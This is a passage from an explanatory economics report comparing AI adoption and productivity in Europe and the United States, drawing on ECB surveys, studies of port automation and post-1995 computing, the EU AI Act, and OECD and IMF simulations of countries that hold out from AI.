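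*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, written by Colajanni and published by the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, reports a positive relationship between AI adoption and labour productivity, strongest for image recognition and process automation. Her fixed-effects regression removes lasting differences, such as one country always being more productive than another. It can't rule out that something else, such as a new manager or a rise in demand, increased both AI use and productivity, so it shows only an association. Eurochambres' members run programmes that help businesses adopt AI.

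Neither study reports what happened to competitors. If AI raised output per worker by 4% at firms employing half of a country's workers, the national average would rise by about 2%, provided those firms took no sales from other domestic firms. If they did take some, as robot users apparently did, the national gain would be smaller.

Data on whole industries avoid much of this problem because they include both winners and losers. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that productivity has grown faster in industries that adopted more AI, in both Europe and the United States, with no clear change in employment. Adopters' gains are therefore less likely to have come entirely from their competitors, although Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the faster growth.

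### Container ports, where automation may save little

Automation doesn't always make a business more productive. The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation*, a 2021 report from an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, assessed whether port automation projects had achieved their aims. It found 53 partly automated terminals, with about 4% of the world's container capacity, and none fully automated. According to Freight News, the automated ports were no more productive than conventional ones. A port's organisation, location and size mattered more.

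The Forum also found no compelling case for automation on handling costs or safety, according to WorldCargo News' *Port automation ‘not entirely convincing’, says report*. Lloyd's List's *Benefits of terminal automation questioned* adds that productivity gains were limited to gateway terminals (those serving the surrounding region) with steady cargo volumes. A terminal that handles containers no faster might still save money by employing fewer people, but port automation may be "so-so", replacing workers without saving much.

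Comparisons between ports have the same weakness as simple comparisons between firms. If ports with high wages or difficult sites are more likely to automate, automated ports could look no better than others even though the machines helped them. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports that early adopters benefited more from automation than they had expected, particularly through fewer stoppages caused by labour disputes and faster truck handling. Their labour savings were only marginally larger than expected.

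In February 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated terminals and allows partly automated equipment only with protections for union jobs. The ban probably did little economic harm at first, since the Forum had found no fully automated terminal anywhere in 2021. The conditions on partly automated equipment could matter more at busy gateway ports. Limiting automation also leaves the country somewhat more exposed to stoppages like the three-day strike that closed these ports in October 2024.

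American importers can't switch to foreign ports as easily as London's customers could switch to Rotterdam, so the contract is unlikely to drive much cargo abroad. If it keeps handling costs unnecessarily high, American importers and exporters will bear most of the extra cost. But the contract runs until 2030, and the Forum's evidence was already more than three years old when the dockers ratified it. Automated equipment that wasn't worth buying in 2021 may be worth buying well before the contract expires.

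### From firms to countries

When one domestic bookkeeping firm takes 30 clients from another, the country gains only from the lower cost of the work and from the ten clients who previously went without bookkeeping. When the firm takes the 30 clients from a foreign competitor, the country also gains export income. But the firm needs 24 people to serve those clients, and if they leave other jobs, the country loses what they produced there. The national gain is the export income minus that lost output, so it can be much smaller than the new sales.

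The loss to the country whose firms lose the clients likewise depends on how much its displaced workers produce in other jobs. If its 30 displaced bookkeepers soon produce 90% as much in other work, it loses a tenth of their output, but if none of them finds work, it loses all of it. Faber's estimates suggest that such adjustment can be slow. They imply about 330,000 fewer manufacturing jobs in Mexico and about 270,000 fewer jobs overall, so other industries made up for fewer than one in five of the lost manufacturing jobs.

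Countries can also adjust to lost sales through a fall in national wages, which a single firm can't bring about. If all of Spain's exporters lost customers at once, Spanish wages would tend to fall, and the exporters' lower costs would help them win some customers back. The 10% job loss at Spanish firms without robots is therefore a poor forecast of unemployment in a country without AI. Much of the damage there could instead come through lower pay or, if the country has its own currency, through a weaker exchange rate that makes imports more expensive.

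## The United States and Europe: computers after 1995 and AI today

Lagarde and Draghi warn that Europe may miss the gains from AI, and they have its experience with computers in mind. From the mid-1990s, American firms got much more out of computers than European firms did, although both could buy the same machines. The productivity gap that opened then has never closed. How much of it came from policy is still in dispute, and the same dispute has started over AI.

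### The gap that opened after 1995

Western Europe spent the decades before 1995 catching up with the United States in productivity. Van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer (2008), in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, calculate that output per hour in the 15 countries that made up the EU before 2004 grew by 2.4% a year from 1973 to 1995, twice the American rate of 1.2%. From 1995 to 2006, American growth rose to 2.3% a year and European growth fell to 1.5%.

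Over the 30 years to 2025, output per hour rose by 85% in the United States and by 29% in the euro area, according to Bick and colleagues. That is about 2.1% and 0.9% a year. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is close to the higher of Lagarde's two scenarios for AI, so a gap of that size has occurred before. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because the best-known American series leaves out government while the European one covers the whole economy.

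Europe's output per hour therefore fell by about 30% relative to America's, even though it grew in nearly every year. This relative loss was also a forgone gain if Europe could have done what America did, which depends on why it didn't.

Van Ark and colleagues trace the gap to two groups of industries. The United States had a larger industry making computers and chips, where productivity was rising very fast. But much of the gap came from services that used computers, above all wholesale and retail trade, finance and business services. European supermarket chains could buy the same scanners as American ones, but a chain that links its tills to its warehouses can restock without anyone counting tins only after it has reorganised its warehouses, purchasing and staff.

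Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness puts more weight on the makers of technology. According to the report, EU productivity growth over the previous two decades roughly matched America's, excluding the tech sector. The two accounts cover different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement. The American boom was also short. Output per hour grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and then the surge faded (Frey, 2026, *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*).

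The disagreement matters for AI. Faster adoption is the remedy if Europe fell behind because its shops and banks used computers badly. But if it fell behind because it had no companies like Microsoft or Google, equipping every accountant in Europe with American software would leave most of the gap in place.

### Management, labour law and the size of the market

In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) separated the effect of firms from the effect of the rules around them by studying workplaces in Europe that belonged to American multinationals. These workplaces had to follow European labour law and serve European customers, yet they got more output from their computers than workplaces owned by other multinationals. Workplaces that an American company took over also became better at using computers. The American owners were quicker to reward and promote good performers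 and to deal with bad ones. According to Bick and colleagues, such practices account for most of American firms' higher investment in computing and most of their higher returns on it.

This limits what European regulation can explain, since the rules evidently didn't stop a well-run firm from profiting from computers. Regulation could still be part of the explanation, because a multinational can afford employment lawyers and send over managers trained under looser rules, while a family firm with 40 employees can't.

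Schivardi and Schmitz make a similar argument within Europe. In *The IT Revolution and Southern Europe's Two Lost Decades*, they compare Italy, Spain and Portugal with Germany, and argue that weak management made computers less useful to southern firms, which then had less reason to buy them. All four countries were in the EU, so EU laws are an unlikely cause of the differences between them, though national laws could be one.

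Labour law is the main suspect for Schoefer (2025), whose *Eurosclerosis at 40* revives an older complaint that European rules on jobs and pay make it slow and expensive to move workers around. Suppose software costs €100,000 and would save a firm two salaries of €40,000 a year. If the firm can cut both posts at once, the software pays for itself in 15 months. If each dismissal costs €30,000 in notice and severance, it takes two years, and a cautious owner may not bother. (The figures are invented.)

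In his report, Draghi blames Europe's divided market and its shortage of risk capital. A start-up in Texas can sell to 50 states in one language, while one in Lisbon soon has to deal with another country's tax office, insolvency law and consumer rules as it expands. The Lisbon start-up also finds fewer investors willing to risk large sums. Nearly 30% of the billion-dollar start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

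Policy has a small direct role in the management studies' explanation of the gap and a central one in Schoefer's. Draghi's explanation is also mostly about policy, but largely about things governments failed to do, such as finishing the single market, and repealing a restriction on technology wouldn't fix those. Economists haven't agreed on what percentage of the gap is due to policy, and they can't simply add the explanations up, because they overlap. For example, strict dismissal rules may be one reason managers tolerate poor performance, and a small market lets badly run firms survive.

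### How many Europeans use AI

The share of euro-area workers who use AI in their jobs rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to an August blog post from the European Central Bank (ECB), *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (Sondermann 2026). Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that the post used a survey of about 20,000 people a month in 11 countries and found that users work with AI on about three days a week.

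The ECB published a second post, *AI, jobs and prices* (Meyer 2026), in November. *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that 44% of workers were using AI at least weekly in August and 18% daily. According to *Use of AI by European workers is no lower than in the US* (Sizov 2026), a Ukrainian report on the post, the ECB's economists consider the weekly figure comparable with the American one, and more Europeans than Americans use AI every day. If that is right, the adoption gap that worries Draghi has largely gone, at least by the crudest measure, the share of workers who use AI.

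Bick and colleagues found a large gap only months earlier, when they surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in January and February 2026. They asked the same questions in every country, which makes their comparison cleaner than one between two separate surveys. In the United States 43% used generative AI for work, against 32% in Europe, where the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. The gap had widened since the previous summer, because use had risen by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by about one point or less in Germany, France and Italy.

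That is hard to reconcile with the ECB's jump of 11 points between 2025 and 2026. European use may have risen sharply after February, or people who regularly answer a central bank's questions may be keener on new tools than their colleagues. Counting users also doesn't measure how much they use AI. Bick and colleagues estimate that Americans spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

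Surveys of firms disagree even more.

| Survey | What it counts | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, early 2026 | Workers who use generative AI in their job | 32% (six countries) | 43% |
| ECB worker survey, August 2026 | Workers who use AI at least weekly | 44% (euro area) | Comparable |
| Official surveys, early 2025 | Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | 4% (EU) | 7% |
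| Official surveys, early 2025 (EU) and November 2025 (US) | Firms that use AI for any purpose | 20% (EU) | 17% |
| ECB survey of firms, late 2025 | Firms that report any use of AI | Over 70% (euro area) | No figure |

In the official figures, American firms are well ahead on one measure and slightly behind on the other. Bick and colleagues think the American figure of 17% is too low because the American survey asks one general question, which people may answer too narrowly, while the European survey asks about eight kinds of AI separately. Using the relationship between the two measures in Europe, they project that 34% of American firms would count as users by the European definition. This is a reasonable guess, but the size of the American lead among firms depends on it.

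The 70% is a much looser figure because it includes firms that have barely started using AI. The ECB reported in June that only 7% of euro-area firms say they use it intensively. Nearly half of the firms that weren't using AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026. This mix of a few heavy users and many light ones is roughly what one would expect early in the spread of a technology. It also fits the pattern of early arrival and light use that Comin and Mestieri found in poorer countries.

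### Data centres, models and what people pay for

Europe's lag is clearest among the firms that supply AI. In *Europe vs the US*, an analysis from the payments company Stripe, Rama (2026) notes that the United States has more data-centre capacity than the next 14 countries combined. Electricity in Europe costs more than twice as much as in the United States. No European model is in the top 20 of two widely used rankings.

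The gap narrows among companies that build products on other firms' models. On Stripe, these American companies have earned about seven times as much as those in the EU, or nearer five times after adjusting for the American economy being about one and a half times as large. There are about five times as many American companies, but the average one is only 50% larger than the average European one. Europe most lacks the rare big success. About 0.5% of the American companies pass $1 million in revenue within a year of joining Stripe, compared with 0.2% in Europe.

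Rama argues that among users the differences "disappear almost entirely", but the data show a larger gap than that suggests. The share of EU consumers who pay for an AI tool is about 60% of the American share. The gap is only a few percentage points because so few people pay anywhere, but it is proportionally large. British consumers pay at almost the American rate, and Europeans who do pay spend slightly more each than Americans. Stripe's data cover only the payments it handles, and the company earns money when AI companies sell more, though its customers include close to 90% of the AI start-ups on a well-known Forbes list.

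Europe is a weak supplier of AI, which sends profits abroad but need not slow adoption. Most countries never made their own computers, and Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, said in a March 2026 speech published by the BIS that not every country needs to invest equally in AI.

### The AI Act has barely begun to apply

The EU's best-known restriction is the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties according to how risky a use is. The EU amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing last updated in October 2026.

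The 2026 amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the most expensive duties. Developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. For high-risk AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery, the deadline is August 2028. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI still started on time, in August 2026. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the EU also simplified obligations for smaller organisations and added bans on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child abuse.

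Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, calls the package's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Firms have more time to prepare, but most of the obligations for high-risk systems remain.

The burden of complying with the EU AI Act would fall mainly on small companies, as it did with the GDPR. The European Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. A software company with 1,000 customers could recover €40,400 by charging each of them about €40. For a recruitment agency with €1 million in annual sales that built its own screening tool, the same cost would be about 4% of a year's sales.

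The high-risk duties weren't in force when Bick and colleagues measured the gap, so complying with them can't have caused it. Firms may have held back because they expected the duties or found the law hard to read, and delaying the duties can prolong that uncertainty. But most of what office workers do with AI, including drafting, searching and summarising, was never high-risk.

### Rules, skills or the way firms are run

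Bick and colleagues estimated how many European workers would use AI if Europe had America's mix of workers, jobs and firms. A country with more programmers and fewer waiters will use more AI even if people in each job use it at the same rate as their counterparts elsewhere. Differences in this mix account for 6.1 percentage points of the 10.9-point gap in AI use between the United States and the average European country in their survey. Two-thirds of that comes from occupation, industry and firm size, and one-third from age, education and sex.

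Large firms adopt AI more than small ones. In the United States, 53% of workers in establishments with more than 250 employees use AI, against 26% in those with fewer than ten. In the smallest establishments, Americans use it no more than Europeans do. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) report in *Adopting and investing in AI* that large firms in the euro area also adopt more, as do young firms and those with stock-market or venture-capital funding. The finding on funding gives some support to Draghi's point about finance.

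The remaining gap almost vanishes once Bick and colleagues account for whether employers encourage staff to use AI. Among workers with no AI training and no tools from their employer, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if not. In the United States, 42% of employees get both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. Firms that reward good performance are more likely to provide both, which looks much like the pattern with computers after 1995.

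This is less conclusive than it sounds. An employer may start encouraging AI because half the office is already using it. Regulation could also slow adoption by making employers less willing to encourage it. If a German manager says nothing about AI because the company's lawyers are worried about data protection, the calculation will attribute the gap to a lack of encouragement, when the cause was the law. Bick and colleagues did not measure regulation, so their figures can't show that it is unimportant.

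Comparisons within Europe are a little more informative. EU law is much the same across member states, yet more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden use AI, compared with fewer than 10% in Romania, Bulgaria, Poland and Greece. Norway isn't a member but applies the GDPR and most single-market law. More than 35% of its people aged 16 to 74 used AI for work in 2025, compared with 15% across Europe, according to Euronews' *AI use at work in Europe* (2026). European rules may reduce AI use somewhat in every country, but they don't prevent a country from reaching American levels.

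Cyprus Mail (2026) reported in March that only 15% of euro-area firms that use AI gave lower labour costs as one of their reasons. Dismissal rules that make it expensive to cut jobs are therefore probably a minor consideration for the other 85%. But some of those firms may never have considered saving on labour because they knew the law would make it difficult. The law may also have deterred other firms from buying AI for that purpose, and the figure would not include them because they don't use AI.

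Sizov, citing the ECB's November post, reports that workers name gaps in skills and knowledge as a leading obstacle, along with worries about privacy and security. In Bick and colleagues' data, however, AI training did not predict higher use once they accounted for encouragement and access to tools. The ECB's economists think clear rules on data could make people more confident about privacy, and they want Europe to introduce safeguards without needlessly slowing investment. Privacy worries could therefore slow adoption and also be a reason to regulate.

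### Whether AI shows in national productivity

The median AI user in the ECB's August post saves three hours a week, or about 7.7% of working time, according to an extract on Human Progress. If half of all workers save that much, the total saving is about 4% of working hours across the economy. Bick and colleagues estimate much smaller savings, 1.4% in Europe and 2.3% in the United States, partly because they surveyed workers earlier and counted any saving of less than an hour as zero. Both estimates rely on workers' guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI.

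Workers also have to turn the time AI saves them into output. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 56% of the AI users the ECB surveyed in June said they completed more work. Those who didn't most often blamed the time they spent checking and correcting what the AI produced.

Frey bases his case against a productivity boom on this problem. A spreadsheet calculates reliably, but AI can make convincing mistakes, so someone who knows the subject must check its work. He calls this the "verification tax". It is low in customer support, where an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, but can be high elsewhere. In one trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, which current systems far surpass, and better tools should need less checking. Frey would reply that their mistakes also do more damage once they move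 money or change code on their own.

Frey also points to the national figures. American output per hour grew at an annualised 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of firms working people and machines harder showed growth of only 0.2%, but that figure covers a whole year, so the difference isn't all due to the adjustment.

US productivity grew by 2.4% a year from the start of 2024, up from 1.6% in the five years before the pandemic, according to Davis in *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, a July 2026 Dallas Fed analysis. Growth was fastest, at 3.7%, in the three sectors whose tasks AI can do best: information, finance, and professional and technical services. These sectors account for 16% of hours worked but 40% of the country's productivity gains over the period. In the rest of the economy, productivity growth has been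 slowing since 2023.

Productivity in finance and software could have grown over those two years for other reasons, so Davis looked at Europe, where the same sectors do the same kind of work but people use less AI. In the EU as a whole, he found no link between a sector's exposure to AI and its recent productivity growth. Across individual countries, the link was stronger where people used AI more, and the United States fitted the pattern. This is suggestive, and more evidence than Frey had, but Davis measures a country's AI use only by its use of Anthropic's Claude, and he calls the result a correlation.

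Bick and colleagues did find a link between AI adoption and productivity growth in Europe, using the share of firms in each industry that had actually adopted AI. Between 2022 and 2024, productivity grew about two to five percentage points more in total in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten points higher. They found no link when they ran the same test on 2015 to 2019, before modern AI, which suggests that the industries adopting AI weren't already growing faster.

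The effect is large enough to raise doubts about the estimate. When applied to the difference in AI use between American and European workers, Bick and colleagues' American estimates imply that US productivity rose about four points relative to Europe's from 2019 to 2025. The time savings that workers report imply a rise of about one point. Firms may be gaining in ways that workers don't notice, for instance by reorganising, but it is more likely that part of the larger figure reflects something other than AI. Only 8% of EU firms used AI in 2021, and hardly more did in 2023, so little AI was in use to raise productivity in the first half of the period.

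In the euro area, productivity has been improving for several quarters, and AI may already be part of the reason, according to an August ECB post covered in The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office but is yet to transform productivity* (2026). Outside the technology sectors, however, an ECB study found no significant difference in productivity between euro-area firms that use AI and those that don't, as Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports. AI has probably raised American productivity in a few sectors by now, but in Europe it is too early to tell, and nobody can yet measure the cost of slower adoption from the national accounts.

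### Why a correlation of 0.66 proves little

Advocates of faster adoption sometimes use a simpler comparison across countries. In *AI Is a Productivity Engine for the US Economy*, Long cites an ITIF calculation for 26 rich countries in 2024. The correlation between the share of firms using AI and output per hour was 0.66, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For manufacturing firms it was 0.72. Long concludes that policymakers should accelerate adoption.

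The correlation is real, although with 26 countries its true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.8. However, output per hour reflects everything a country has built up over a century or more, including its schools, roads, courts and machines. Suppose firms in one country produce twice as much per hour as firms in another, and 40% of them use AI compared with 10% in the poorer country. If AI raises output per worker by 4% at the firms that use it, as Aldasoro and colleagues estimated for Europe, the extra adoption adds 1.2% to the richer country's productivity, and the rest of the 100% difference has nothing to do with AI.

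High productivity could plausibly cause AI adoption rather than result from it, because productive countries have more large firms, more graduates and more money to spend on software. Comin and Hobijn found that rich countries were also the first to take up a wide range of older technologies, so the correlation between wealth and early adoption existed long before there was any AI to adopt. In ITIF's own figures, the correlation was already positive in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when very few firms could have gained much from AI.

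## Simulations of AI adoption across countries

No country has gone without AI for a decade while the rest of the world used it, so economists have to simulate the cost. The closest thing to a direct test is in *AI meets trade*, an OECD study from March 2026. It estimates how much AI will add to incomes in the OECD and G20 countries over ten years, then simulates removing AI from one country at a time.

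### From a task to a sector

The OECD team starts by multiplying three numbers for each sector in each country:

*productivity gain over ten years = gain on a task when AI helps × share of the sector's tasks that AI can help with × rise in the share of firms using AI*

The first number is 30% everywhere, the average of the three most precise results from experiments with AI tools, which range from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. The second is the share of tasks exposed to AI, based on ratings of what language models could do in 2023. A task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. The share is 48% in finance, but only 10% to 20% in construction. The third number is a forecast, and the table uses invented figures for it to show how the formula works.

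| Sector | Gain per task | Tasks exposed | Rise in adoption | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, country that adopts quickly | 30% | 48% | 40 points | 5.8% |
| Construction, same country | 30% | 15% | 40 points | 1.8% |
| Finance, country that adopts slowly | 30% | 48% | 5 points | 0.7% |

Builders in the first country gain more than bankers in the second, even though AI can do much less of a builder's work. The same pattern holds in the full results. The OECD team calculates that if every country adopted AI at the American rate, AI would add at least about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth everywhere. At their own forecast adoption rates, the countries with the smallest gains would get about 0.1 percentage points a year.

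Much depends on the adoption forecast, which assumes that intensive use of AI spreads along the same S-shaped curve in every country until it reaches 80% of firms. The slow scenario uses the steepness of electricity's adoption curve, the medium scenario that of computers and the internet, and the fast scenario that of mobile phones. Countries differ only in where they start. In 2024, about 6% of American firms and 1% of Chilean firms used AI in their core work. In the fast scenario, that share rises over ten years by 57 percentage points in the United States and 28 in Chile.

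Chile is only about five years behind on the same curve, even though this gap looks huge. After another ten years on the curve, both countries end up just below the 80% ceiling, two or three points apart. The OECD's ten-year horizon happens to end at about the time when leaders and followers are furthest apart, so a longer forecast would show a much smaller gap.

The starting adoption rates are also partly guesswork. Only about 30 countries have usable official figures, so the team estimated the others from income, internet use, education, research spending and the number of data centres. This gave India an adoption rate of 0.04%. But other surveys had found more AI use in India and China than in the United States, so the team mostly assumed instead that both countries were 50% ahead of the United States.

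None of the study's more than 30 candidate predictors measures how strictly a country regulates AI. The study can therefore estimate what slow adoption costs, but not how much of that cost comes from restrictions.

### Adding trade

The second stage puts these productivity gains into a model of world trade with 76 countries and 45 sectors, based on trade in 2019. When AI makes a sector more productive, its prices fall. Customers at home and abroad buy more from it and less from its competitors, and workers move to other sectors. Wages and prices adjust until firms sell everything they make and every worker has a job. The model then compares real income per person before and after, and splits the change into three parts:

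*change in real income = domestic contribution + foreign contribution + competitiveness effect*

The domestic contribution is residents' gain from their own producers becoming more productive. The foreign contribution is their gain from cheaper imports. The competitiveness effect, which the OECD calls the allocation effect, is their gain or loss as customers switch between domestic and foreign producers.

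Suppose 80% of what people in a country buy comes from home production and 20% from abroad. AI raises productivity by 5% at home and 8% abroad. Residents gain 4% from their own producers and 1.6% from foreign ones, or 5.6% in total if neither side loses customers. Now suppose the country doesn't adopt AI. The 4% disappears and the 1.6% remains, but its exporters have to cut their prices to keep up with foreign competitors. If that costs residents 1.3%, they end up 0.3% better off. (These figures are invented too.)

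The team multiplies the model's results by 1.5, a rule-of-thumb adjustment for the extra investment that usually follows a rise in productivity.

| Speed of adoption | Assumed AI capabilities | Extra growth in real income per person across the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Language models of 2023 | 0.03 to 0.4 points a year |
| Medium (central scenario) | The same models with additional software | 0.1 to 0.95 points a year |
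| Fast | The same models with additional software | 0.2 to 1.2 points a year |

Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of each range, and Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top. In the central scenario, a country at the bottom falls about 8% behind one at the top in ten years, all else being equal. AI still makes both countries richer than they would have been without it.

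Cheaper imports account for much of the gain in the countries that gain least, up to half in central and eastern Europe and more than half in parts of Latin America. On these figures, Krugman's point about American technology holds for the world as a whole, since countries that use little AI still benefit when others use it.

### One country holds out

To test whether a country could benefit from cheaper imports without adopting AI itself, the OECD team reran the central scenario once for each country. Each run assumed no AI adoption in that country and normal adoption everywhere else.

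The median OECD country still gained, but only about 0.03 percentage points a year. After ten years, its people would be roughly 0.3% better off, or €120 a year for someone earning €40,000. Cheaper imports alone would have brought a much larger gain, but lost competitiveness cancelled nearly all of it. In a summary of the study, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues conclude that countries cannot "free ride" on AI adoption abroad.

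Results for individual countries depend on what they export. Ireland and Luxembourg are both extremely open to trade and benefit more from cheaper imports than almost any other country. Without AI of its own, Ireland gains 0.14 points a year, while Luxembourg gains only 0.03. About three-quarters of Luxembourg's exports are finance, information services and similar work that AI makes cheaper for its competitors, compared with about 40% of Ireland's.

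Commodity exporters such as Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia also lose a lot of competitiveness, even though AI does little to improve mining or drilling. Buyers have little preference for one country's oil over another's, so a small fall in costs elsewhere forces every exporter to match the lower price.

For Britain and Israel, which specialise in finance and information services, the competitiveness loss is about 0.2 points a year. This is about a quarter of what they would gain by adopting AI, which implies a full gain of around 0.8 points, the same as in the lower of Lagarde's two scenarios. Once cheaper imports are included, Britain would gain at most about 0.1 points a year without adopting AI. After ten years, its income would be about 7% lower than if it had adopted.

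Most of that 7% comes from productivity gains that British firms never made. These account for roughly 0.5 of the 0.7 points a year that Britain forgoes, and Britain would miss them even if no other country adopted AI. The other 0.2 come from lost competitiveness. The example of Home and Foreign had the same pattern, which weakens the version of the argument that relies on competition between countries. In this model, the best reason to adopt AI is that it makes people more productive.

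In the experiment, a country that holds out is therefore poorer in two of the three senses, because it falls behind its rivals and forgoes most of what it could have gained. There is little evidence of the third, an absolute loss. Income rises by 0.03 points in the median OECD country, and the study's discussion mentions no country that ends up poorer than it started. But with a median gain this small, a few countries may end up slightly poorer. The team says the size of the losses when one country holds out can also depend on how readily customers switch between suppliers in different countries, though this matters little when every country adopts AI.

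Yıldırım ran a similar experiment on the EU as a bloc. When the EU adopts AI slowly or not at all while other countries adopt it at medium speed, its share of world income falls by 2.5% to 4.1%. The larger fall would reduce the EU's share from the 14% that the Council of Economic Advisers reports for 2025 to about 13.4%. The EU's income would then drop only if AI added less than about 4.3% to world income over the decade. In the OECD's central scenario, the United States gains about twice that much and many poorer countries gain much less, so Europe's income probably changes little either way.

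The experiment shows that imports mostly can't replace domestic adoption. It keeps AI out of every firm for ten years, which no European government proposes, so estimating the cost of an actual law requires estimating how much adoption the law prevents.

### What European rules might cost

*Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity in 31 European countries by a total of about 1.1% over five years. Its method comes from Daron Acemoglu, who had calculated a gain of about 0.7% for the United States. He multiplied his estimates of the share of tasks AI could help with (19.9%), the share of those tasks in which using it would be profitable (23%), and the resulting cost savings (15%).

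Misch and colleagues are more optimistic than Acemoglu about what AI can do, but less optimistic about how much European firms will use it. They assume that European firms can profitably use AI in 18% of the tasks it could do, because lower wages in Europe mean that firms gain less by saving labour. In their data, each extra euro of hourly pay is associated with a 0.75-percentage-point rise in the share of firms using AI. Wages predicted adoption better than the cost of capital, the use of computers or the education of the workforce. Repealing EU rules would therefore not eliminate all of Europe's lag in adoption.

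To estimate the effect of regulation, Misch and colleagues identified the work that three kinds of rules cover. National licensing laws reserve some occupations for qualified people. The AI Act covers "high-risk" uses and the most powerful models. Privacy law matters most in information services, finance and health care. They then assumed that AI could do only half as much of this work as it otherwise could.

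| Rules | Reduction in Europe's productivity gain from AI |
|---|---|
| National licensing of occupations | About 15% |
| EU AI Act | About 15% |
| Data privacy laws | 10% |
| All three together | Well over 30% |

The 50% was chosen "for illustrative purposes", as a middle course between rules that have no effect and rules that stop AI use altogether. Nobody has measured it. Because the method is mostly multiplication, the result rises and falls with this assumption, so the 30% should not be quoted as a measured effect of European regulation. If the rules cut AI use in the affected work by a tenth instead of a half, the combined reduction would be about 7%. If they stopped it completely, the reduction would be more than 60%.

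The comparison between the three kinds of rules is more useful, though it also assumes that each rule affects the work it covers equally strongly. Licensing laws, which long predate concerns about chatbots, cost as much as the AI Act. But licensing requirements don't necessarily prevent the use of AI. A lawyer can draft a contract with AI and sign it as before, in which case the law limits only how many lawyers the firm can cut.

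Cutting a 1.1% gain by well over 30% loses roughly 0.4% of output after five years. That is about four times the measured cost of the GDPR, but still small. Both the gain and the loss could be much too low, because they depend on the 23% estimate, which is for image-recognition systems that each firm builds and runs for itself at a cost of $2 million to $3 million. An accountant who pays a monthly subscription needs to save far less for AI to be worth buying. According to the study that produced the 23%, the share could reach about 80% if AI became much cheaper to deploy. Misch and colleagues note that the gains would then be about three and a half times as large. If regulation cut those gains by the same proportion, it would cost more than 1% of output.

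Their central figure also comes from only one of 44 scenarios. Estimates for Norway range from near zero to 5.1%. Their model excludes foreign trade, so it leaves out the cheaper imports and lost customers that the OECD study was designed to measure.

### Countries that lag without restricting AI

Simulations find that poorer countries would gain much less from AI than rich ones, for reasons other than bans. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Eugenio Cerutti and other IMF economists that AI will add roughly half as much to productivity growth in low-income countries as in advanced ones. Poor countries have fewer of the office jobs that AI helps with, and they are less prepared to use it. Tavares and Wingender, who worked on the estimate, argue that better preparation and access could narrow the gap but probably not close it.

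Even half may be too optimistic, because the IMF estimate assumes that adoption will follow an index of how prepared each country is. Chaar and colleagues point out that ChatGPT use per person is about ten times lower in low-income countries than in high-income ones, a much wider gap than the index implies. Slow internet reduces AI use, and a lack of electricity prevents it entirely. Chaar and colleagues also looked at whether poor countries can skip older technologies. Many adopted mobile phones without first building landlines, but they made no similar jump to advanced factory automation.

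Trade may help latecomers learn. A Mexican parts supplier that works with American car makers may copy its customers' use of AI. When the OECD team assumed that such learning is as strong for AI as it has been for patents, the learning made little difference. When they assumed it was about six times stronger, Mexico's gains from AI tripled, and those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rose by 40% to 90%. The stronger assumption is a guess, chosen so that Latin American countries would adopt AI about as fast as the slowest EU members. A country that bans AI would gain nothing from such learning, because its firms couldn't use what they learned.

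### How the assumptions affect the results

The OECD's ratings of what AI can do date from 2023, and even the scenarios with additional software assume that year's language models. Today's systems can do far more. The experiments behind the 30% gain are mostly from the same period, and more recent ones on legal work found gains of 34% to 140%. Updating these inputs would raise the estimated gains from adoption, and so the losses of countries that hold out.

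The model also assumes that AI doesn't change total employment. This is a common simplification over ten years, but it can make outcomes look better than they would be for a country that holds out. When that country's banks lose foreign clients, the model assumes their staff move straight into other work. Faber's estimates for Mexico suggest that such moves can be slow. The median hold-out gains only about 0.3% over the decade, so the gain would disappear if roughly one worker in 300 lost a job to foreign competition and never found another. The assumption can do the same for adopters, since some of their workers may also have trouble finding new jobs.

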